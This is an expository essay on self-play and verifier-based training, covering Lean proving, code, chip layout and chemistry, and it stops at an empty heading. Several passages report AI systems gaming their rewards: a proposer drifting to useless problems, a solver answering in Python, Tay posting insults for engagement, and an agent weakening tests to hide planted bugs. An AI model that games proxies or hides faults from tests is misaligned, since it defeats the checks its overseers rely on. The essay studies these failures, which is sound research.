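A proposer and solver that train together tend to plateau, though in principle they could keep improving as long as they have compute. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why by training much longer than earlier experiments had. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, and aimed to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems.

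For each problem that the solver hadn't solved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one. The proposer's reward was

(1 − p) × g

where p is again the solver's success rate. The reward was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. The second factor, g, came from a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scored how relevant and clearly stated the new problem was.

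Without the Guide, the proposer gradually began to produce useless problems. More than 80% of its problems eventually required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10% of the original problems. The conclusions of its problems also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these problems, but practising on them didn't help it with the original set. In another test, Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems. Training then did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set.

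The Guide prevented the drift, but its measured benefit was small. Based on curves fitted to the results, training would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, give or take about 1.1 points. Bailey and colleagues also shaped the Guide's judgement during a long trial run, by reading the generated problems and rewriting its instructions to mark down the flaws they saw.

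The solver can also cause a plateau by becoming too predictable. With one common training algorithm, the solver soon produced nearly the same proof on every attempt at a task, so it solved each task either always or never. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

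Freezing the proposer, as AlphaProof does with the model that writes its variants, also prevents drift. But in this experiment the solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problems the frozen proposer could write, so fewer of them were useful for practice.

With the Guide and the better algorithm, the predicted final solve rate was 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7B model had solved more of the problem set than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts per problem. This comparison favours the small model, because it had trained on these problems and the large model made only about 13,000 attempts in total.

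### When no verifier is available

Some training methods treat a model's most common answer as correct when there is no other way to check it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 35% of its attempts and one wrong answer in 45%. With enough attempts, a majority vote will almost always pick the wrong answer. If training then rewards that answer, the error becomes more common.

Test-Time Self-Play avoids voting by training on easier problems whose answers a computer can check. It adapts the model to a single hard programming problem. The proposer writes a related program, then a problem that the program solves. Running the program on test inputs gives the correct outputs. One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any K numbers that include it. An easier problem from the proposer is to find the largest number that divides at least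 K numbers in the list.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested self-play with Qwen3-8B on recent programming problems that the model could solve only occasionally. With no verifier for the target problem, self-play raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. A form of majority voting did slightly better when the right solution was the model's most common one. But voting did much worse when the right solution came second and failed when it came third or lower, while self-play still worked some of the time.

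The method still needs a computer to run the practice programs, so it can't be used in the same way for essays or advice. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta tried self-play on general instructions, where no program can settle which answer is best. A separate reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, scored the solver's answers. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver scored badly.

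After this self-play training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct won 40.6% of comparisons against its original version. After ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions, it won 40.9%. The original model would win about a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. The two methods therefore did about equally well, but neither made a large difference.

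Kuba and colleagues also found that, with a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that was plainly unhelpful. They reduced the problem by having the original model score the quality of each exchange and adding that score to both players' rewards. Both players then gained from a sensible exchange, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

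Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for the second view in 2025. Models trained on checked attempts outperformed their base models when each had one try at a problem, but with many tries the base models caught up and often solved more.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and training raises this to 60%. The trained model looks far better with one attempt, but the base model has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training also reduces the success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, only the base model can solve that problem, and it probably will within 256 attempts.

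Test-Time Self-Play made almost no difference on problems that the base model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. Chae and colleagues studied Absolute Zero and likewise found that its gains were often limited by what the base model could already do.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from Bailey and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of their problems unsolved after 4 million outputs. Training with a proposer and Guide solved almost 10% of these after 8 million. Ordinary training might also have solved some of them if it had continued to 8 million outputs, but its progress had slowed. The new method solved problems from this group steadily from the start, which is hard to explain by improved reliability alone.

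The two views also differ less than they seem to. A proof that a model would find once in a billion attempts is technically within its existing range, but making that many attempts is impractical. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to one in a hundred, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

### Self-play at the leading laboratories

Self-play methods for language models already existed by October 2025. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL had appeared months earlier, and Meta's researchers had published Language Self-Play in September. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October that language models had no equivalent of self-play, which was out of date if taken literally.

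The remark holds up better as a judgement about results. Self-play took AlphaZero from random moves to superhuman chess. The later language-model experiments started with capable models, usually with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and often gained only a few points over good alternatives. SPADE's lead over hand-written environments and Bailey and colleagues' longer runs are evidence that self-play can work for language models, but neither shows a model improving indefinitely this way.

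Outsiders can't tell how much the leading laboratories use these methods. DeepSeek described the training of R1-Zero, but OpenAI and its main competitors reveal little about where their training tasks come from. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba helped write three of the papers above, though publishing a method doesn't show that a company uses it in its products. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. If the reports are right, those laboratories don't yet expect their models to write enough good environments.

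### Unfamiliar games

General language models can now play some games without self-play training on each one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long game. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models. The 37-point gap depends on human-designed software around the model.

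DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, while Astra is one general model, although OpenAI may have trained it on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. That benchmark tests how well a player can work out a new game, whereas AlphaZero had to beat the strongest existing programs at games that people had studied for centuries.

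## Criteria for predicting the next domain, 2017–2026

After AlphaGo Zero, researchers asked which other domains would shift to self-play. Most of the criteria they proposed are conditions for useful practice, such as an accurate simulator or automatic scoring. Judged against past cases, these two conditions are fairly good at identifying domains where practice helps, but much worse at identifying those where a program can do without human examples. For example, they would have wrongly put Nim in the second group.

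### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2017

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls that Hanson thought accumulated knowledge about each domain, and specialised parts from many companies, would matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor, although it had a simpler design and used none of the knowledge people had built up about Go. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side.

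Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He said that to resist self-play, other domains would have to depend on many facts that even a very fast thinker can't work out alone, that people took centuries to collect, and that an AI can't quickly absorb from people. He doubted that all three conditions hold.

Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Because most software solves problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, he thought one narrow success was little evidence about the economy as a whole.

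Yudkowsky later wrote that he had understated his case, because systems that generalise had turned out to need little complexity in their design. Language models fit that description, but they learned their facts from human text, so they don't show that a program can do without accumulated human knowledge.

### Signs drawn from early successes, 2018

Irpan (2018), a reinforcement learning researcher at Google, listed the field's successes and looked for what they had in common. He found five properties that make learning easier:

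- The learner can generate almost unlimited experience.
- Researchers can begin with a simplified version of the problem.
- The learner can play a competitive game against itself.
- The reward is clear, learnable and hard to game.
- If people have to add intermediate rewards, these come often.

Irpan considered none of these criteria essential, but thought that a problem was more promising if it met more of them. In one of his examples, which had no opponent, a program designed neural networks and was rewarded for the accuracy of each network after training. Even an improvement from 70% to 71% increased the reward, so the program needed only 12,800 attempts to produce a leading design, while other problems took millions.

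In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), researchers described two conditions for self-play that most domains lack. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said that self-play had succeeded only in worlds that a computer could simulate perfectly. Pedro Domingos pointed to the difficulty of writing a good objective. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, was meant to engage people on Twitter. It posted racist insults because they did this best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

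Finn's description was accurate in 2018, but walking robots and racing drones have since learned in imperfect simulators. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) suggests why a rough model can be enough. A robot trying to leave a building doesn't need to predict the colour of the bathroom tiles. Predicting every possible video frame hundreds of frames ahead is hopeless, but predicting the kinds of things that can happen is much easier. Gigaflow made a similar simplification by leaving out camera images.

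### The bitter lesson, 2019

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) predicts that methods that can use more computing will overtake those that rely on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if the computing available to them will stay constant, which would make adding human knowledge the main way to improve a program. But far more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Adding human knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back. Sutton names two methods that can use the extra computing, search and learning, and counts self-play as a form of learning.

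KataGo gives a rough idea of how much human knowledge helps. It took 1.55 times as long to train without its hand-made Go inputs and two small rules about passing. If the cost of computing halves every two years, cheaper hardware offsets the cost of the extra training in about 15 months (24 × log₂ 1.55).

Sutton's examples include several kinds of change. Deep Blue won through massive search but used a hand-written evaluation function. Speech recognition and computer vision moved from hand-written rules to learning from large training sets, without self-play. "The Bitter Lesson" therefore predicts that hand-written knowledge will lose ground, but not whether self-play or human data will replace it, or which domain will change next. Stockfish is an awkward case because its hand-written pruning rules are themselves a way of getting more out of search. These rules are still in use more than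 20 years after Deep Blue, even though computing has become cheaper.

### Hassabis and Educating Silicon, 2024

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, gives three conditions for a suitable problem:

- It has a massive number of possible solutions.
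- It has a clear objective to optimise.
- It has either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

Hassabis's conditions identify problems that suit AI, but a problem can meet all of them without suiting self-play, because they require either plentiful data or an accurate simulator. In 2018, Quanta Magazine raised the idea of treating protein folding as a game in which a program tries to beat its own best score. AlphaFold instead learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades.

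Educating Silicon asks more specifically why self-play worked so well in chess and Go, and lists seven ingredients:

- The game is its own perfect simulator.
- The simulator is cheap to run.
- Most games end in a win or a loss, not a draw.
- The players are about equally strong.
- Games are fairly short, at about 40 moves in chess and 200 in Go.
- Players have fairly few options at a time.
- Programmers have ways to stop training from going in circles.

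Educating Silicon argues that self-play is harder outside two-player zero-sum games, and that even rewards that are quick and easy to compute don't guarantee success. The adventure game NetHack had such rewards, but language models still scored close to zero on it at the time.

One of the article's guesses was that OpenAI had made mathematics and coding learnable by rewarding individual steps of reasoning as well as final answers. Within weeks, DeepSeek published a method that worked with rewards for final answers alone, and the author added a correction.

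### Wei and Karpathy, 2025

In 2025, Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A new diet is the reverse, since anyone can invent one in a minute and testing it takes years. Wei lists five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
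- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

He predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five criteria. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, the kind of problem AlphaEvolve works on.

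Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. An answer key does this for a mathematics contest, and a good set of tests does it for a programming problem.

Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he says that tasks lacking the first four properties rarely become popular benchmarks. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks and can't show that AI does worse on them. The prediction is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable problems, so anyone can explain a failure by saying that the problem had no solution.

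Karpathy reduced the criteria to three in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The environment has to be resettable, so the learner can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt. He summed this up as how far an AI can practise something. A chess program meets all three criteria, but a real drone meets them poorly because a crash can break it.

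### One list and eleven past cases

These proposals overlap heavily. Merged, they give nine criteria.

| Criterion | Proposed by |
|---|---|
| Accurate simulator, or practice on the real thing | Quanta Magazine, Hassabis, Educating Silicon |
| Many cheap attempts, each with a fresh start | Irpan, Hassabis, Educating Silicon, Wei, Karpathy |
| Automatic verdict that is clear and hard to game | Irpan, Hassabis, Wei, Karpathy |
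| Little luck in the verdict | Wei |
| Frequent or graded rewards | Irpan, Wei |
| Two evenly matched sides with opposed interests | Irpan, Educating Silicon |
| Short attempts with few options | Educating Silicon |
| A way to stop training from going in circles | Educating Silicon |
| Too many possibilities to try them all | Hassabis |

The list omits Irpan's advice to simplify the problem because that is a choice researchers make, and Sutton's cheaper computing because it affects every domain at once. Yudkowsky's closed system is included under the simulator criterion, since the rules of a closed system contain every relevant fact.

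The next table applies six of the nine criteria to eleven past cases. It omits the other three because they hardly distinguish the cases. All eleven have too many possibilities to try every one. Attempts take reasonably few resources in all of them, if the driving is simulated. Programmers now have ways to limit circling in any of the two-sided games.

| Domain | Accurate simulator | Automatic verdict | Little luck | Graded reward | Two opposed sides | Short, few options | Main source of judgement |
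|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | self-play |
| Chess | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | self-play, with hand-written search |
| Go | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | self-play |
| Poker, two players | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | self-play |
| Stratego | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | partly | self-play |
| StarCraft II | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | human games, then self-play |
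| Diplomacy | partly | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | human games and self-play |
| Formal proof | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | human text, then checked attempts |
| Code | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | no | human text, then checked attempts |
| Driving | partly | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | human examples, on real roads |
| Nim | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | a hand-written rule |

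Diplomacy gets "partly" for its simulator because a program can compute the moves but not how people will react to them. Code gets "partly" for its verdict because tests can reject correct programs or accept bad ones.

### Which criteria sort the cases

An accurate simulator and an automatic verdict best predict where practice works. Practice became a major source of strength in eight of the nine domains with an accurate simulator, and it helped in eight of the nine with a full automatic verdict. Nim is the exception in both groups. Driving has neither in full, and it is the only domain where deployed systems still learn mostly from human examples. Language models improved greatly at coding despite faulty tests, so the verdict doesn't have to be perfect.

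However, neither condition shows whether a program needs human examples first. StarCraft II, formal proof and code have accurate simulators, but programs in all three began with human data.

Having two opposed sides is a better guide to whether self-play will produce top programs without human examples. Self-play did so in five of the seven domains with opposed sides and in none of the other four. The exceptions are StarCraft II and Nim, so this criterion sorts nine of the eleven cases correctly. That score depends on the choice of cases, though. Walking robots and the racing drone Swift also did without human examples, but they had no opponent, so including them would make the score nine of thirteen.

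Short games matter less for predicting the next domain than Educating Silicon suggests. Ataraxos's training games in Stratego averaged almost 1,300 moves, more than six times the figure for Go. The number of options a player has may matter more, since it was a major reason AlphaStar needed human games.

A domain that depends heavily on luck can still shift to self-play if a program can make many attempts quickly. Backgammon and poker both involve a lot of luck, yet backgammon was the first domain to shift and poker shifted before Stratego. Suppose a new strategy wins 55% of games against the old one. After 25 games, chance typically moves the win rate by 10 percentage points, which is enough to hide the 5-point advantage. After 400 games, chance moves it by only 2.5 points. A backgammon program can play 400 games quickly, but running 400 diet trials one after another is impractical because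 each takes years.

The presence of graded rewards is a poor predictor of which domains will shift to self-play. Chess, Go and Stratego programs learned from final results alone, while simulated drivers earn rewards at every waypoint. Graded rewards matter more when the learner has no opponent, as in Irpan's example of network design. Wei suggests creating graded rewards by averaging pass-or-fail results over many attempts, but the average is zero for any problem the learner never solves.

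Another early criterion was how well positions can be evaluated by simulating random games. A Communications of the ACM commentary on AlphaGo questioned whether its method would extend to games where this works less well than in Go. The criterion failed when AlphaZero later extended the method to chess without simulating any random games.

Nim meets almost every criterion, but self-play fails on large boards. Only Irpan's list allows for this failure, because it includes a reward that is learnable as well as clear. But he gave no advice on how to recognise a learnable reward, apart from trying it. None of the lists considers the quality of the existing hand-written method. In Nim, a few lines of code already play perfectly, and in chess, the hand-written search was too good for self-play to displace.

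### A list made from successes

Irpan acknowledges that he started from a list of successes. Educating Silicon started from chess and Go, and Hassabis from problems his company had solved. A property that all the successes share may be just as common among the failures.

Unpublished failures could greatly distort the record. Suppose 100 domains have an accurate simulator and an automatic verdict, and self-play works in 40 of them. If researchers publish all 40 successes but only 4 of the 60 failures, the published success rate will be 91% instead of 40%. Zhou and Riis's work on Nim is valuable partly because they studied a failure in detail.

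The table has the same weakness. It contains only one outright failure, and the people who marked it already knew how each case had turned out. Even with only yes-or-no answers, nine criteria allow 512 combinations, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. The table can show that a criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient, but not how much weight to give it.

### The era of experience

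Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a much broader prediction than any of the lists. They expect experience that AI systems generate themselves to become the main source of improvement and eventually to dwarf the human data used in today's systems. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or will soon, and that imitation can't produce discoveries no person has made. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

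David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton admit that earlier systems of this kind never got beyond closed problems with a single, exact reward. They think rewards from the real world can extend these systems to open-ended problems. At present, people often judge a language model's answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would have someone bake the cake and report how it tasted. The system could then discover recipes that the expert would have wrongly rejected.

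One proposal is to use a neural network to choose which of the many things a system could measure should count toward its reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network combines signals such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. Feedback on how satisfied the user is then corrects the network over time, so a little human feedback directs a lot of independent learning.

Measurable signals are plentiful, but they don't necessarily show whether a system is behaving well. Tay's engagement figures came from real users but were a poor measure of its behavior. Sony's team had precise data on every collision in Gran Turismo and still couldn't write a satisfactory rule for fair driving. Silver and Sutton's scheme relies on user feedback as a safeguard, which works only if users notice what has gone wrong.

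Real experience is also slow to collect. If a health assistant with a million users had to wait a month to see whether its advice worked, it would get 12 million results a year. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, and the assistant would need more than three and a half years to collect as many results. Each result would also be much noisier, because people's health changes for many other reasons.

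### Simulators and a complex world

Simulation is one way to avoid the wait. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion to pursue simulation and self-play. The sum reflects investors' confidence, but it is not evidence that the approach will work outside games.

Sutton, by contrast, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore only an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver and Sutton agree that experience should replace human data, but they are now pursuing different sources of it.

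Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, made a related objection in TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning for the real world* (2022). He considered training in a simulator and then fine-tuning on real experience a limited approach because of the domains where learning is most needed.

Simulators can still work for some tasks, even though the premise of the big world hypothesis is hard to deny. A simulator can leave out most of the world if the missing parts don't change which action is best, or if the policy can recover from the errors they cause. For example, ANYmal's controller walked over mud and snow that its simulator didn't model, because it could correct its steps as it went.

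The hypothesis is stronger when the simulator lacks what the learner needs to find out. A simulator can't show how a new drug affects the liver if nobody knows the mechanism, and more practice in it won't help. Diplomacy is a milder case because DORA could simulate every move but not what people expect of an ally. Yudkowsky described such hard-to-learn facts in 2017, and they remain the best reason to expect some domains to resist self-play.

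Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise because he considered games "a very, very unusual thing". Educating Silicon also warns against extrapolating from AlphaZero, since other problems may have no equivalent of self-play. The table partly supports them, because every domain where self-play used no human examples is a board or card game. But people can create some of the conditions for self-play that other domains lack, as DeepMind did when it generated millions of formal practice problems for AlphaProof.

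## Domains that have not yet shifted

In software security, chip design, chemistry, finance, medicine and law, people still supply most of the judgement, either as written rules or as examples. The criteria from past cases suggest which of these domains would suit learning through practice, but not how much that practice would cost. Estimating the cost roughly requires knowing the number of trials, the cost of each one and how much chance affects the results.

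### The cost of practice

Ataraxos, the Stratego program, trained on 163 million games for under $8,000, or about $0.00005 a game. The table shows what 163 million trials and 10,000 trials would cost at higher prices per trial.

| Cost of one trial | 10,000 trials | 163 million trials |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00005 (a simulated Stratego game) | $0.50 | $8,000 |
| $0.10 | $1,000 | $16.3 million |
| $100 | $1 million | $16.3 billion |
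| $10,000 | $100 million | $1.63 trillion |

The last three prices are round numbers for illustration. Ten cents might pay for running a program's tests, $100 for making and measuring a chemical sample, and $10,000 for following one patient through a trial.

Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. If each trial takes a day, 10,000 test rigs would need about 45 years to run 163 million trials. They could run 10,000 trials in a day, but the learner couldn't use the results of one trial to choose another, because they would all run at once. With 100 rigs running for 100 days, the learner could use each day's results to choose the next day's trials.

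At $100 a trial, practice therefore becomes affordable if prior knowledge cuts the number of trials from 163 million to about 10,000, a 16,300-fold reduction. Researchers have measured much smaller savings. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash because of a better learning method. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that a chip-layout program that had practised on other chips achieved a result in 6 hours that an unpractised one only came close to after 48 hours. Another thirtyfold saving and an eightfold one would together reduce 163 million trials to about 680,000, which would still cost $68 million.

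Some problems need few trials, such as Irpan's example of network design, which took 12,800. In others, human examples can replace the most wasteful part of practice. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes a program for the strategy game Generals.io with a small computing budget. A program that moves at random on a full-size board almost never captures the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The paper's program therefore first imitated 16,320 games involving strong players, selected from 347,000 recorded matches. Straka, Lisý and Schmid's program for the same game could do without human examples partly because its simulator was so fast, but a domain with expensive trials can't rely on fast simulation.

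### The cost of noise

Luck adds to the number of trials. To detect an improvement of size d over a known standard, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

trials, where s is the standard deviation of a single result. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In a game without draws between nearly equal players, s is about 0.5. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% therefore takes 7.85 × (0.5/0.05)², or 785 games. For a 51% win rate, it takes about 19,600.

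A comparison that takes 785 games of Stratego costs about 4 cents. With trials that cost $100 each, it would cost $78,500. A learner can improve without testing every adjustment this carefully, because random errors tend to cancel over many adjustments, but its developers still need such tests to find out whether a new version is better than the old one.

### Forecasting from smaller problems

Developers rarely know in advance how much practice a hard problem will take. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested whether easier versions of the problem can predict this. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder.

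Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies during training. Each pair of copies he compared played 1,024 games, enough to detect a gap of about 4 percentage points. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could also measure how far each network was from perfect play.

Strength followed a similar curve on every board. It stayed low at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, and levelled off at perfect play. With each step up in board size, it took four times as much computing to improve on random play at all, and seven times as much to reach perfect play. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions became more accurate as Jones included more board sizes.

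Reaching perfect play on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one GPU. If the time grows sevenfold with each added row and column, an 11×11 board would take about six days and a 13×13 board about 300 days. Jones did not test boards that large. A program can also beat people long before it plays perfectly.

He also found that a program given ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play. Developers can therefore move some of the computation from training to use, which suits domains where a decision can take hours.

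Jones warned that such smooth growth might be specific to Hex. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), later researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also small board games with exact rules. Self-play succeeded on small Nim boards but failed on large ones, so results from a few easy cases can be misleading. A forecast needs results from several problem sizes, and it becomes doubtful if the compute required starts to grow faster from one size to the next.

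### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software repair is the closest of these domains to shifting. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained one language model to both plant and repair bugs in real software projects. When planting a bug, the model works out how to run the project's tests, damages the code, and removes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage. When repairing a bug, it sees the damaged code and the original versions of those tests, which specify what the code should do.

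A program checks each bug before the model practises on it. Enough tests must pass on the original code but fail on the damaged code. Each damaged file must also contribute to the bug, so restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass.

If a share s of the repair attempts succeed, the bug earns

1 − 1.8s

when s is between 0 and 1. It earns −0.8 if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and −1 if it doesn't pass the checks. A bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it repairs four times in eight earns 0.1. Like Absolute Zero's reward, this favours bugs that the model can repair only occasionally. Failed repairs also become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make better than deleted code does.

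The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a model trained on human-written bug reports and tests. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified make the size of the gain on that benchmark uncertain, but they affect the comparison between the two models less because both were scored on the same tests.

This method is closer to learning from checked attempts than to self-play, the term Wei and colleagues use, because tests decide whether each repair works. It also still relied heavily on human work, since the model had already learned from human code and the projects came with human-written tests. Wei and colleagues argue that some such material is necessary, because a person who could only experiment with Python would learn how the language works but not what programmers have built into real software.

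The main limit on self-play in software security is how much the verifier can check. A working attack proves that a program has a security flaw, but no test suite can prove that none remain. Automatic tools can detect when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, so finding and repairing memory errors is the part of the field most likely to shift. These tools can't detect that an online shop is letting one customer see another's orders, because the program may be doing exactly what its code specifies. Checking for that requires someone to write down the rule that customers may see only their own orders.

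Good evidence for a wider shift would be a model that trained on bugs it had planted itself and then found more unknown flaws in widely used software than a similar model trained on human bug reports. Both models would need the same amount of compute, and the flaws would have to include design errors as well as memory errors.

### Chip layout

A modern chip contains large blocks, called macros, such as memory arrays and processor cores. Their positions affect the chip's speed, power use and size, and there are too many possible arrangements to try them all. In 2021, Google researchers published a reinforcement-learning method in *Nature* and claimed that it produced layouts at least as good as human designers' in under six hours. Google later named it AlphaChip.

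AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places the large components (macros) one at a time. A conventional method then positions the small components between them. The reward depends on estimates of wire length, component density and routing congestion. There is no opponent, so AlphaChip learns from checked attempts rather than self-play.

The estimates are only a proxy for the finished chip's quality. A full evaluation requires other software to place and connect all the small components. Google's suggested settings now use 200 rounds of 256 layouts, or 51,200 layouts in total. If each full evaluation took five hours, one machine would take 29 years to finish them all. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists power delivery and electrical behaviour among the factors that determine layout quality, and proposes learning the reward from expert layouts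 instead.

Researchers still dispute whether AlphaChip beats older methods. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that it lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with a shrinking share of those that make it worse. Markov later published a version of the critique as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

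Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that the critics had not tested their method properly. They said the main study behind Markov's critique did not first train the program on other chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested older kinds of chip. They also report that *Nature* investigated their paper and upheld it, and that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its TPU chips. They point out that Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools.

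*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised since the reply) repeats the team's earlier study with most of these objections in mind. It uses Google's own pre-trained network, 256 collection processes, twice the suggested number of training rounds and newer chip designs. Human designers and simulated annealing still did better, with much less computing. On larger versions of one design, AlphaChip also had problems with stability and computing needs, which is a bad sign by Jones's method of comparing problem sizes.

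The evidence from public designs now favours the critics. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work in real chips, but not that learning was better than well-tuned annealing. In a blind internal study in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 (3 ties) and another 15 to 1 (4 ties). Licences prevent Google from publishing the details. Patrick Madden, another critic, asked in Communications of the ACM why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks itself.

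Chip layout has not shifted mainly because it lacks a quick test that matches the quality of the finished chip. The older methods are also strong, as Stockfish's search is in chess. If the field shifts partially, learned programs will most likely handle one stage of the work. According to *A2Perf* (2025), designers use the learned layouts as a starting point and then refine them by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) instead uses learning to improve an existing layout, which gives the learner more information and more frequent rewards.

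A public test could change this forecast. Given the same amount of computing as annealing and commercial tools, the learned program would have to beat them on the speed, power and area of finished designs, and keep its lead as the number of macros grows.

### Materials and drugs

In chemistry, scoring a candidate molecule takes little compute, but the score is often wrong. Suppose one molecule in 10,000 has a desired effect, and a simulator flags 90% of the molecules that work but also 1% of those that don't. Out of a million candidates, it would flag 90 that work and 9,999 that don't. Testing all the flagged molecules at $100 each would cost about $1 million. About one test in 112 would find a working molecule, compared with one in 10,000 without the simulator.

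A simulator with many false positives is therefore still useful for choosing experiments. It is much less useful as the only source of reward, because a learner would exploit its errors, as happened with the simulated cars in Tartu. A larger training run would produce more molecules that score well but fail in the laboratory.

The cost of real trials is the main obstacle to self-play in materials research. The most likely partial shift is to a robotic laboratory that chooses its own next experiment within a narrow family of materials. Such a laboratory could measure a property like conductivity within hours or days. If the measurement error is as large as the improvement sought, it would need only about eight repeats to detect the improvement over a known standard.

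Drug discovery is further from shifting to self-play, because a molecule that binds to its target in a test tube may still harm the liver or fail to help patients. Learned systems can choose which molecules to make, but people have to run slow trials to find out whether a drug works. A simulator whose predictions of side effects in humans held up in later trials would change this forecast more than a better learning algorithm would.

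### Trading and negotiation

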